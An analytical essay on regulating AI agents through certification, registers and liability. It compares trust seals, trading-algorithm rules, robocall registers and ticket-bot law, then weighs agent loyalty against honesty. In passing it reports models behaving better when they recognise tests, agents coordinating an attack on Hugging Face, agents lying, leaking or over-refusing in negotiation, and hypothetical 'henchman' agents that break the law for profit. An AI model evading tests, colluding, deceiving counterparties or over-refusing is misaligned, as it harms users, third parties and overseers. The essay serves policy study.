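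An agent may also behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were being evaluated, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. o3 is now an old model, and the size of the effect could be quite different in current ones.

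A certificate can badly understate how often an agent breaks a rule if the agent behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2 per cent of tasks it believes are real and never in tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 900 of 1,000 trials, only the other 100 can reveal a breach, and it has a 13 per cent chance of completing those without one (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). The tester would then report an upper bound of 3,000 breaches per million tasks, but the agent would commit about 20,000 in a million tasks it believed were real.

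Some harm doesn't appear in any test of a single agent. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a larger group that had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. If each of 700 agents independently had a 0.3 per cent chance of finding a way into a system, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.997^700, or 88 per cent. An agent that succeeds can quickly share its method with the others on a message board. Although the attack happened in a test without the usual safeguards, it shows that testers need to examine groups. Overuse is even harder to detect by testing agents one at a time, because each of the 10,000 agents that check a small shop's stock may be behaving reasonably.

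Certifiers could avoid some of these problems by checking real transactions. They could, for instance, buy jackets anonymously through the marketplace and hold them under a tap. The seller's agent would have little to tell the certifier apart from an ordinary customer, and the results would describe the version then in use. However, 1,000 clean purchases would give the same upper bound of 0.3 per cent and, at 100 per jacket, cost 100,000. This also wouldn't work for rare and serious breaches, because the certifier would have to wait for the harm it is supposed to prevent.

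### The trust seals that marked worse websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals from organisations such as TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, which certified how the sites handled personal data. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether the seals identified trustworthy sites. A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy ones. Edelman judged trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites, signed up with a fresh email address to count the junk mail that followed, and installed any programs on offer to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed being a member of SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

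The sample was about half a million of the most popular sites.

| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. The difference shrank but remained when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or email forms, which helps test whether certified sites did worse because they were more complex and so had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The difference also seems to have grown over time. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 later proved untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of those on its list in January 2006.

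The evidence that BBBOnLine did better is weak, because it rests on three bad sites and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Edelman writes that the result also held among complex sites, but the estimate printed for them is in the opposite direction.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings. It said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a bad site can fix its privacy policy and keep sending junk mail. The study shows that visitors who took the seal as a general sign of honesty were mistaken, but not that TRUSTe misapplied its rules, which didn't limit junk mail or bundled adware.

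TRUSTe had little reason to be stricter, because its clients paid it up to $7,999 a year. It relied heavily on their self-assessments. It reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and by Edelman's count none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change. Esther Dyson, who now advises the .agent bid, co-founded TRUSTe and later called it "a little too corporate". BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, but it had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog, and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

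AIUC has a similar conflict of interest. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps applicants prepare, tests their agents, issues the certificates, and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The company also chooses its own auditor. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies, whose clients paid for their own ratings. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

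AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a better safeguard than TRUSTe had, but how much better depends on how much of each claim AIUC itself pays. If another insurer carried most of the risk and AIUC earned a commission, AIUC would still gain from certifying more agents. An insurer also pays only when someone makes a claim, so it loses nothing if a shopper never notices that a jacket was misdescribed.

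### Would the AI AGENT Act's safeguards help?

To keep certification bodies honest, the June draft would bar the FTC from recognising any body that is "owned or controlled by" a single agent provider or large platform, or that gets most of its revenue from one. This would stop a platform from setting up a certifier it controls to approve its own agents. It would not have excluded TRUSTe, whose problem was that all its clients preferred a certificate that was easy to get. TRUSTe had more than 1,500 certified sites in 2006 and could lose any one of them without much trouble.

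A stronger rule would stop providers from choosing their certifier. The FTC could assign one at random and pay it from a common fund, so certifiers wouldn't lose business by being strict. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes when they are negligent, and publishing the complaints they receive. Publishing complaints seems the easiest to add, since the draft already requires the FTC to set up a complaints procedure.

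Recognised bodies would also have to carry out "periodic assessments", but the draft sets no interval and doesn't require a new assessment when a provider changes its model. Even a promise of regular checks may not be enough. The FTC (2015) approved a settlement with TRUSTe over allegations that, between 2006 and 2013, it skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it had promised. TRUSTe was certifying websites, which probably changed more slowly than agents do. The FTC would need to set a maximum interval between assessments and audit the certifiers' records itself.

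A certificate in good standing would create a rebuttable presumption: the FTC would assume the provider had met its duties until someone produced enough evidence against it. Davis Wright Tremaine confirm that the introduced bill keeps this presumption. The presumption is reasonable for duties that a certifier can test, such as staying within a user's spending limit. Suppose an agent passed 1,000 clean trials of that duty, and investigators later checked a random sample of 2,000 real purchases and found 12 over the limit. If the agent's failure rate were 0.3 per cent, the upper bound from the test, they would expect to find about six, and would find 12 or more only about 2 per cent of the time. That should be enough to rebut the presumption, and investigators could make such a check using the records the draft requires agents to keep.

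The presumption is harder to justify for loyalty, which Goodman doubts anyone can yet verify. A certifier might find no sign of disloyalty because its tests can't detect it, yet the user would still have to overcome a presumption that the agent was loyal. Congress could limit the presumption to duties that can be tested reliably, and to the version of the agent that the certifier examined.

The presumption covers only the duties in the Act, which protect the agent's user. The U.S. Senate draft requires a certifier's standards to "meet or exceed" those duties, so a certifier could add a rule against deceiving counterparties. But if providers can choose between certifiers, a certifier that adds this rule will probably lose clients to those that don't, unless marketplaces require it.

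## What happened when other automated actors were registered or licensed?

No register or licence for AI agents has run long enough for anyone to measure its effect, but regulators have tried both with simpler programs. Trading algorithms, automated diallers and ticket-buying bots resemble AI agents in that they act faster than people can supervise them and their operators can profit at others' expense. The rules for trading algorithms have been the easiest to enforce, because every order passes through a broker that is responsible for it. The US made phone companies digitally sign calls and join a register, which made callers easier to trace but did not clearly reduce unwanted calls. A US law against ticket bots went almost unused for eight years.

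### Why every order goes through a broker

Ordinary investors have to trade on a stock exchange through a broker that belongs to it, and each order carries that broker's identifier. Some US brokers used to let customers trade under the broker's identifier without checking their orders, a practice called "naked" access. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned it in November 2010, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule Preventing Unfiltered*. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to keep controls that limit its financial exposure, even when the orders come from a customer. The controls must also help prevent erroneous orders and enforce preset credit limits.

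The rule relies on the broker's ability to stop an order before it reaches the market, and doesn't require anyone to register an algorithm. Suppose a customer has a credit limit of $1 million and a bug makes its program order $50 million of shares. The broker's software rejects the order because it exceeds the limit, so nobody has to find a culprit or collect a fine afterwards. The chance of detection, p, can be close to 1 for breaches that are visible in the order itself. It is lower for spoofing, in which a trader places orders it intends to cancel, to give a false impression of demand. Each of those orders looks normal, so the broker has to study many of them to see the pattern.

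The SEC brought its first case under the rule against the trading firm Knight Capital. The SEC (2013) found that Knight had left a disused and defective function in its order-routing software. On 1 August 2012, new code, installed incorrectly, activated this function, and the software could no longer detect when it had filled an order. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error, but nobody acted on them.

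Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC could pursue a licensed firm with money, but a shopper who buys a jacket from an untraceable agent has no such firm to pursue. The case is weaker evidence that the rule prevents harm, because the accident happened almost two years after the SEC adopted it. Knight's trading loss was also 38 times the penalty, so the firm already had a strong reason to avoid such accidents, whereas a merchant gains when its agent lies about a jacket and only the sanction discourages the lie.

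Brokers still make similar mistakes. FINRA, US brokers' self-regulatory body, reports that some firms set their limits at unreasonable levels and others run several separate control systems without considering the total (FINRA's *Market Access Rule*). These findings show that inspectors know which firms to inspect and what to look for, but they don't measure how much misconduct the rule has prevented.

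### Numbered algorithms in Europe and India

The EU's MiFID II law, which has applied since January 2018, regulates the algorithm as well as the firm. A firm that trades by algorithm has to notify its national regulator, test its algorithms before using them, and be able to cancel all its open orders at once. It largely certifies the tests itself. Orders generated by an algorithm carry a flag, and the records identify the algorithm.

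Exchanges must also be able to slow orders and limit how many a firm sends for each trade it completes, and they can charge more for orders the firm later cancels. These rules protect a shared resource, much as a small shop might want to limit how often shoppers' agents check its stock. The exchange can apply its rules because it knows which member sent each order, but the shop may see only requests from thousands of unrelated addresses.

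Such controls can partly fail. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators, whose rules derive from MiFID II, fined the bank about £62 million in 2024.

India has come closest to registering automated agents for the general public. Suppose an investor in Mumbai pays a small software company for a trading algorithm. Under SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), issued by the country's securities regulator, the process works like this:

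1. The exchange approves the software company as a supplier, and the broker makes its own checks.
2. The broker gets the exchange's permission for the algorithm.
3. The program connects to the broker from a fixed internet address, using a key specific to that supplier and client.
4. Every order carries an identifier issued by the exchange.
5. If the algorithm malfunctions, the exchange can use a "kill switch" to halt every order with that identifier.

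SEBI makes the broker legally responsible as the principal and treats the software company, which it doesn't regulate, as the broker's agent. The broker therefore has to handle customers' complaints and watch for prohibited activity. This avoids the problem of pursuing a supplier that has few assets or could close and reopen under another name. Reopening that way is much harder for a broker, because it needs its own permission to trade.

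The rules are stricter for a "black box", an algorithm whose logic users can't see. Its supplier must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed report on the algorithm, and register it again whenever the logic changes. An AI agent built on a large language model would presumably count as a black box, so its supplier might have to register it again each time the developer changed the model.

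SEBI needed more time than it had planned, even though it had only a small number of brokers to deal with. It postponed the start from August to October 2025, then gave unprepared brokers until April 2026. SEBI (2025) set three interim deadlines, for applying to register products, completing the registration and joining a test session. Brokers that missed them could not take on new retail clients for this kind of trading from 5 January 2026. The sanction was easy to apply because the exchanges could see who had registered, and it let late brokers keep serving their existing customers.

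Investors who write their own algorithms have to register them only above a speed that India Today NE's *Why algo trading is vital for an efficient capital market* gives as 10 orders per second. A program sending nine orders a second could place 202,500 orders in a trading day of six and a quarter hours without registration. The exemption gives brokers a reason to pass off ordinary customers as programmers. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported that the National Stock Exchange warned brokers against this in November 2026. Clients who use the exemption must sign a statement that they qualify and give up access to the exchange's complaints procedure for losses caused by the algorithm's logic, so a mislabelled customer would lose a protection meant for ordinary customers.

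A broker that fails to obtain the statement may have to pay 5,000 rupees per client, up to a total of 100,000. If it failed to obtain statements from 1,000 clients, it would pay only 100 rupees for each, which may well be less than it earns from them. The problem is the size of the penalty, since the broker already knows who its clients are.

It is too early to tell whether the Indian rules have reduced misconduct, but they may be changing who sells the algorithms. Mint's *Sebi’s algo rules spark race among brokers to build in-house strategies* reports that brokers are developing their own products to win customers. The three largest brokers had about 59 per cent of active clients in February 2026. A broker that is responsible for outside suppliers has reason to prefer its own software. If the law made Amazon liable for visiting agents, Amazon would have a similar reason to admit only its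 own agents.

### Signed calls from unwanted callers

Phone networks offer the closest test of identifying actors without checking their conduct. Callers can display a false number, so a fraudster can seem to be calling from a bank. To prevent this, the FCC requires phone companies to sign calls under the STIR/SHAKEN system, which resembles the signed web requests proposed for AI agents. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), the caller's phone company attaches a digital signature, the caller's number, and a grade of A, B or C for how much it knows about the customer and the customer's right to use the number. The company that delivers the call then checks the signature.

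Callers pay the phone companies that grade their calls. Numeracle, a caller-identity company, told the FCC that phone companies are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". TransUnion reported that 89.4 per cent of calls from the ten companies that generated the most robocalls had an A, the top grade. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2025* also found that the ten largest signers of robocalls gave most calls an A.

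An A grade clearly doesn't keep robocalls out. These figures don't show that calls with an A are more likely to be robocalls than other calls, because that depends on how often ordinary calls get an A. Some of the grades may be correct, since a company can have the right to use its number and still lie about a car warranty. Similarly, an accurate signature on a selling agent's listing wouldn't guarantee that the listing is true.

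Signatures also get lost on the way, probably because some calls pass through older equipment that can't carry them. According to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, only 44.4 per cent of calls arrived with one. In TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, eight organisations raised the problem of older equipment and five complained of undeserved A grades. A phone company that refused every unsigned call would block more than half of its traffic, including calls from doctors and schools. Websites will face a similar problem with unsigned visitors until most legitimate agents sign their requests.

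### What the phone register achieved

Since 2021 the FCC has also kept the Robocall Mitigation Database, a register in which phone companies describe what they do to stop illegal calls. It has more than 11,000 entries, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). Other phone companies must not accept non-emergency calls directly from a company that isn't in the register. Removal therefore cuts a company off from the whole US network, which is a much heavier sanction than losing one customer or one website.

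For several years the FCC did little to check what companies wrote. Some uploaded a tax document or other unrelated papers in place of a plan, and one filing used the personal details of someone with no connection to the company. The FCC began removing entries in large numbers in 2025:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ordered 2,411 companies to correct their entries or explain themselves |
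| 6 August 2025 | Removed 185 companies |
| 25 August 2025 | Removed 1,203 more |
| 2 September 2026 | Removed another 14 and gave networks two days to block them |

The FCC (2025) noted that all 185 companies in the first group had appeared in at least one traceback, in which investigators follow a suspicious call back through the networks to its source. It removed the much larger second group for missing information. Some of those companies may have been careless or inactive, so removing them may not have stopped many calls. In September 2026 the FCC (2026) was still removing companies mainly for failing to correct their entries.

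Most of the illegal calls seem to come through a few companies. In December 2025, four months after the mass removals, the telecoms company ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls it had analysed, and 45 accounted for 90 per cent. If those shares hold across the network, removing those 45 could do more to reduce illegal calls than removing 1,203 companies for poor paperwork. But the FCC can easily prove that a form is incomplete, while a company accused of carrying illegal calls can say it didn't know about them.

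The available figures don't show a clear fall in robocalls after three years of signatures and registration. The FCC received 906,622 complaints about robocalls from 2020 to 2024, which In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes as a significant decrease. That period ended before the mass removals, and people may also complain less because they have given up or stopped answering unknown numbers. The call-blocking company YouMail estimated that Americans received 50.5 billion robocalls in 2021, when the register opened, and 52.8 billion in 2024. Its count includes lawful calls such as appointment reminders, and volumes might have risen further without the rules.

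Companies can also return under another name after the FCC acts against them. The FCC links One Owl Telecom to two earlier companies that it had ordered to stop, which had the same staff, internet addresses and customers. It suspects that other companies keep "dummy" entries under spare names to use if they are removed. A removed company needs the FCC's consent to register again, but this stops only those that the FCC recognises. The FCC is considering whether to require a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the company doesn't. The bank would then have a reason to examine the applicant, because its own money would be at risk.

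### Making the next company answer for the call

Phone companies are already supposed to make sure that the companies sending them calls aren't sending large numbers of illegal ones. The FCC has let each company decide how to do this, and some have done very little. Companies learned from repeated tracebacks that a firm called SK Teleco was the source of scam calls, but consumer advocates say they kept carrying its traffic. The FCC removed SK Teleco in June 2026, after finding that it had not properly answered 16 traceback requests.

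In May 2026 the FCC proposed requiring phone companies to verify another provider's owners, bank details, physical address and record of past investigations before doing business with it, and to cut off any company likely to be the source of illegal calls. Checking phone companies is more practical than checking every caller, because the US has about 471 million phone connections but only about 11,000 registered phone companies. The FCC also proposed a base penalty of $2,500 for each call that results from breaking these rules.

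That penalty could make carrying illegal calls unprofitable. Suppose a phone company earns half a cent for each illegal call it passes on. In the condition g > p × s, g is $0.005 and s is $2,500, so carrying the call is profitable only if p is below 0.000002. The FCC would have to prove just one illegal call in 500,000 to remove the profit. It would also have to collect the money, and a small company can disappear before it pays, which is another reason for the letter of credit.

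The FCC has a harder task than a stock exchange. A scammer needs only one willing phone company among thousands, because that company can pass the call to others that have no direct contact with the scammer. If 99 per cent of 11,000 companies refused to serve scammers, scammers could still use the other 110.

### Ticket bots and a reluctant gatekeeper

The US Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 prohibits bypassing the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits for public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It also prohibits reselling tickets that the seller knew, or should have known, were obtained this way. The Act created no register or licence, and the FTC and state attorneys general have to find offenders before they can sue them.

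The FTC brought its first cases in January 2021, against three ticket brokers in New York. The judgments came to $31 million, but the brokers could not pay, so the FTC settled for about $3.7 million, or 12 per cent. It had brought no other cases by March 2025, when President Trump ordered it to enforce the Act rigorously. An operator who used bots in those years had a very small chance of being punished.

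In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland. It alleged that the company and its affiliates had bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in 14 months for nearly $57 million, and had resold some of them for about $64 million. They allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, which had a limit of six per customer. Each account could have stayed within the limit, since the average was 5.6 tickets, but the total was more than 45 times what one customer was allowed. The company disputes that the Act covers the way it buys tickets.

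A month later the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation. They alleged that Ticketmaster had knowingly let brokers exceed its ticket limits, and cited an internal review that found five brokers with 6,345 accounts between them. Ticketmaster can earn a fee when a broker buys a ticket and another when the broker resells it on Ticketmaster's site. Live Nation is contesting the case. If the allegations are right, Ticketmaster could have stopped many of the purchases but earned more by allowing them.

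The Act's effect on the number of bots is hard to measure because a successful bot looks like a fan. So few cases were brought before 2025 that a strong effect is unlikely. The cases also show that card payments alone don't reveal who is buying, because a broker can spread its purchases over many cards and accounts. Identifying the broker takes someone with access to the records and a reason to connect them.

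### Which conditions hold for AI agents?

Enforcement worked best where programs had to pass through a gateway, the enforcer could trace payments, and the gateway's owner was liable for the programs it let through.

| | Gateway | Traceable money | Liability of the gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock orders | A broker, then an exchange | Yes, through trading accounts | Strong |
| Automated calls | Any of about 11,000 phone companies | Often not | Weak until recently |
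| Event tickets | Usually one seller per event | Yes, but spread over many accounts | Untested before 2025 |
| AI agents on a large marketplace | The marketplace | Usually, through sellers' accounts | Mostly left to the marketplace's own rules |
| AI agents on the open web | None shared by all websites | Only when the agent pays or gets paid | Little |

A large marketplace meets the first two conditions, since it controls its sellers' accounts and income. But the Ticketmaster case suggests that it may be slow to act if it earns commission on every sale. Lawmakers could require it to refund a buyer if it had ignored earlier complaints about the same seller. That would give it a reason to act on complaints without making it responsible for every listing in advance.

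On the open web, an agent banned from one forum can go to another, and no rule requires the second forum to refuse it. The phone register does impose such a rule, which can work because a phone company always knows which company handed it a call. A website often can't tell whether a request comes from an agent or a person, let alone which company is behind it. A legal duty to turn away unregistered agents would be unfair to websites that can't reliably recognise them.

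Payments give AI agents something closer to a broker. If the jacket leaks, a shopper who paid by card can ask the card issuer to reverse the charge because the goods were not as described. The bank that processes the merchant's payments usually has to cover the refund if the merchant can't, so it has a reason to drop merchants who attract many disputes. This already works for sales that agents make, but it doesn't cover agents that post false reviews or overload a website without buying anything.

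Whoever controls the payment still sees less than a stockbroker does. A broker can check an order against a credit limit before sending it on. A bank can check the price of a jacket and the name of the seller, but unless the buyer complains, it won't learn that the jacket isn't waterproof.

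## Can an agent be bound by common rules and stay loyal to its user?

An agent can follow a rule that requires it to tell the truth and still serve its user well if the rule lets it keep secrets, the user knows about the rule in advance, and rivals have to follow it too. For example, a seller's agent may have information that a jacket leaks before anyone buys it, while a marketplace or a bank can't tell this from its records. Requiring the agent to tell the truth about the leak would protect buyers at the seller's expense. Lawyers already work under rules much like this, but the threat of losing a career, which helps enforce those rules, doesn't work on an AI agent.

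### One negotiation and four responses

Suppose the jacket firm has 200 jackets whose seams let in water after a few washes. It tells its agent about the seams and orders it to conceal them. Sound jackets sell for 100 each, but buyers who knew about the seams would pay only 40, so concealment is worth 200 × 60 = 12,000 to the firm. The marketplace requires sellers to disclose known defects. A retailer's agent then asks whether the seams have any known problems. The selling agent could

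- obey the firm and answer that there are none,
- refuse to answer falsely but carry on negotiating,
- withdraw from the sale, or
- report the defect to the retailer or the marketplace.

Refusing helps a careful retailer, whose agent can treat the missing answer as a warning, but it falls short of the disclosure the marketplace requires. Withdrawing keeps the firm's agent out of the fraud, but the firm can still finish the sale without it. Reporting protects the retailer best, but the firm loses the 12,000 and can no longer confide in its agent.

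Tests of agents' loyalty have mostly looked at whether agents protect their users. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) gave agents tasks such as selling a used car for $15,000 without revealing that the owner would accept $12,000. They counted six kinds of failure, including leaking the minimum, giving in to pressure, and refusing the owner's reasonable requests, but they did not count lying to the buyer. Nine of the 13 models failed in at most 19.5 per cent of cases, while three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing too much. The methods that Li and Shi tried for reducing leaks made agents refuse more, and those for reducing refusals made them leak more. Requiring honesty towards the buyer would add a third demand to the two that agents already struggle to balance. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates bills by phone.

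*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) includes a duty not to make false claims on the user's behalf, alongside loyalty, confidentiality, diligence and staying within one's authority. But its main measure of success requires only the right outcome and no breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. An agent that lied to get a good deal could still count as a faithful success, so that measure would give developers who tune agents on it no reason to make them honest.

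### How lawyers combine the two duties

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct that US states adopt with changes. Under these rules, a lawyer who negotiates should seek a good result for the client through "honest dealings with others". Three of the rules cover cases where the client wants something dishonest.

| Rule | Basic duty | When the lawyer can reveal a client's secrets |
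|---|---|---|
| 1.6, confidentiality | Keep information about the client secret | May do so to prevent or repair serious financial harm from a fraud in which the client used the lawyer's services |
| 4.1, other parties | Make no false statement of material fact | Must do so if it is the only way to avoid assisting a crime or fraud, unless Rule 1.6 forbids it |
| 3.3, courts | Make no false statement and offer no false evidence | Must do so if nothing else corrects the falsehood, even if Rule 1.6 would otherwise forbid it |

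Although Rule 1.6 only permits a lawyer to reveal a client's fraud, that permission removes the exception in Rule 4.1, which can make disclosure compulsory. Disclosure is seldom compulsory in practice, because a lawyer can usually avoid assisting a fraud by withdrawing.

Under the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Truthfulness in Statements to Others* (1985), the state's version of Rule 4.1, lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer facts to the other side. A lawyer selling the jackets could stay silent about the seams unless another law required disclosure, but couldn't say that the seams had no known problems. Half-truths also count as misrepresentation, so the lawyer couldn't cite an inspection done before the jackets were washed. However, negotiators don't usually treat an estimate of value, or a claim about what a client would settle for, as a statement of fact. The lawyer could call 100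 a fair price while knowing that the firm would take 80.

That resolves a case that developers' usage policies do not resolve. It also prohibits some conduct that looks like ordinary haggling. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* gives a misstated cost figure as an example of a prohibited falsehood.

If a client wants to use false evidence in court, the lawyer must first try to dissuade the client, then refuse to offer it. If the court has already received the evidence, the lawyer must seek the client's help in correcting it, and disclose the truth if neither that nor withdrawing from the case solves the problem. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Candor Toward the Tribunal* (1985) explains that clients must understand this beforehand because a client could otherwise insist on silence and "in effect coerce the lawyer into being a party to fraud".

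Regulators of lawyers disagree about whether a lawyer must correct an earlier false statement to a court when doing so would reveal information that the confidentiality rule protects. The D.C. Bar's *Candor to Tribunal* does not require it.

### What carries over to an AI agent

The distinction between keeping a secret and telling a lie applies well to AI agents. An agent that may keep secrets but not lie can still bargain for its user, which removes much of the apparent conflict between common rules and loyalty. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 150 and a seller would accept 100. If the buyer's agent had to reveal its limit, the seller could hold out for nearly 150. An agent that can decline to answer might settle at 125. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes the same problem and trains agents to control what a counterparty can infer about their users. Its method rewards the agents based on what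 another language model infers, so developers who use it should check that the agents learn to stay quiet rather than to mislead.

Current agents can't be relied on to withhold information without misleading. Miceli-Barone and colleagues scored honesty about price limits from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness, with 2 for withholding information without lying. All five models averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 when playing a side that knew both limits, close to the score for misleading but technically true statements. The lawyers' rule would allow some of these statements as price talk, but similar statements about seams would breach it.

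It is harder to define what it means for an agent to know something. Arizona's bar says that Rule 4.1 requires actual knowledge, which is a higher standard than negligence. A regulator could instead ask whether an agent's statement contradicted its instructions or the documents it had. A firm could evade this test by keeping relevant facts from its agent, so it would also need a duty not to withhold them.

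Withdrawal is also a weaker safeguard for an AI agent than for a lawyer. A client whose lawyer quits has to find and brief another one, which takes time and may arouse suspicion. The jacket firm could open a new session within seconds and leave out the incriminating instruction.

Reporting a user for fraud is riskier than refusing to make a false statement for them, because agents handle so many deals that even a low error rate produces many false accusations. Suppose agents handle 100,000 sales, of which 1 per cent are fraudulent. They correctly report 90 per cent of the frauds and wrongly report 2 per cent of the honest sales. That makes 900 correct reports and 1,980 false ones, so more than two-thirds of the reports would accuse an honest user. A mistaken refusal does far less damage. Agents should probably refuse by default, and report only when a person has reviewed the case or a law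 requires it.

Enforcement is the hardest part of the lawyers' model to apply to AI agents. The ABA says that compliance depends first on lawyers' understanding and willingness, then on the opinion of peers and the public, and only then on discipline. A developer can try to train an agent to have something like that willingness, but outside opinion and discipline have little effect on it. In ordinary agency law, human agents are also personally liable for unlawful acts that their principals order, which gives them a reason to refuse. For an AI agent, someone else has to bear that liability, most plausibly the company that provides it, much as brokers answer for the orders they pass on. The retailer would still need a separate legal claim to get its money back, because a breach of the ABA's rules doesn't by itself entitle the injured party to sue.

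Even lawyers, who have careers and licences to protect, can find the rules hard to apply. In a column for the D.C. Bar, Todd describes research in which many of the lawyers surveyed failed to identify a material fact in a negotiation or to recognise an omission as a misrepresentation.

### Whose orders come first?

One view is that an agent should be a fiduciary, acting in its user's best interests as a guardian does for a child. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues for designing conversational agents this way, while noting that fiduciary law doesn't yet cover them. The best argument is that users can't watch everything an agent does, and the companies that supply agents have interests of their own. Goodman warns of "double agents" that appear to help shoppers but work for the platform. A fiduciary agent would also withhold the user's information from third parties except in extraordinary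 circumstances, such as a criminal investigation.

The main objection is that a duty owed only to the user doesn't protect third parties, such as the retailer left with leaky jackets. The AI AGENT Act has the same weakness because its duties protect the user. But calling the agent a fiduciary doesn't by itself require it to obey the firm, since the law doesn't require human agents to follow unlawful instructions.

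O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, start from that limit. They want agents that are loyal to their users but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when this benefits the user, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. A henchman would break the law for its user whenever g > p × s. With 12,000 to gain and a 5 per cent chance of detection, it would conceal the seams unless the sanction were at least 12,000 / 0.05 = 240,000. A law-following agent would refuse to lie about them whatever the sanction. The best argument for the proposal is that it would work where detection is poor and the operator has few assets.

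O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to follow the law even when their instructions merely create an incentive to break it. This would also cover a firm that never orders a lie but might tell its agent to sell all 200 jackets at full price by Friday. Research they cite finds that people often just name the result they want and ignore how a delegate achieves it.

To make this possible, the law would impose duties directly on agents without giving them the rights of legal persons. Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) calls this the proposal's central innovation. Blycha and colleagues would have a system outside the model check each act against the law in force at that moment. That check might be harder to defeat by rewriting the agent's instructions, but an operator who controls the whole system could leave it out.

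The main objection is commercial. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that every such constraint is "a tax on the principal's goals" and expect healthy demand for henchmen if the law allows them. They are unsure how far the requirement should extend. They think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power and for basic criminal, constitutional and tort law, which leaves much of ordinary commerce undecided. Lying about the seams would probably count as fraud and so fall under those basic laws, but failing to volunteer the defect might break only the marketplace's terms.

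A critic of *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe's earlier statement of the idea, objected that an AI system that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. The jacket case suggests that this isn't enough, because the problem there is what the agent's user prefers. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) doesn't present their ideas as a consensus.

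Others would hold agents to norms stricter than the law. The best argument is that the law leaves harmful gaps. It may not require a seller to disclose every defect, and 10,000 agents can overload a small shop's website without any of them clearly breaking a law. The objection is that somebody has to choose the extra norms. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that a developer who imposes its own idea of harmlessness can make an agent disloyal, because the user loses benefits the law allows. The paper would let agents depart from loyalty only when an act breaks the law.

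The objection that conduct norms make an agent disloyal to its user is convincing when a developer makes the agent bargain less hard without telling the user. It is much weaker against a marketplace rule that every seller accepted before trading. If the rule requires sellers to disclose defects, a firm selling there knew this in advance, and it benefits when its own suppliers have to do the same. It seems reasonable to expect every agent to obey the core of the law, and to add stricter norms where users have agreed to them and their competitors face the same ones.

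### The price of being the only honest agent

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell similar jackets and each chooses an agent that is either truthful or deceptive. If both agents are truthful, each firm earns 100 a month. If only one is deceptive, its firm earns 130 and the other firm earns 40. If both are deceptive, buyers become warier and each firm earns 90. The pairs below show A's earnings first. The sanctions are averages, so a sanction of 40 could be a 5 per cent chance of losing 800.

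| Agents' conduct | No sanction | Expected sanction of 40 | Expected sanction of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both truthful | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| A truthful, B deceptive | 40, 130 | 40, 90 | 40, 70 |
| A deceptive, B truthful | 130, 40 | 90, 40 | 70, 40 |
| Both deceptive | 90, 90 | 50, 50 | 30, 30 |

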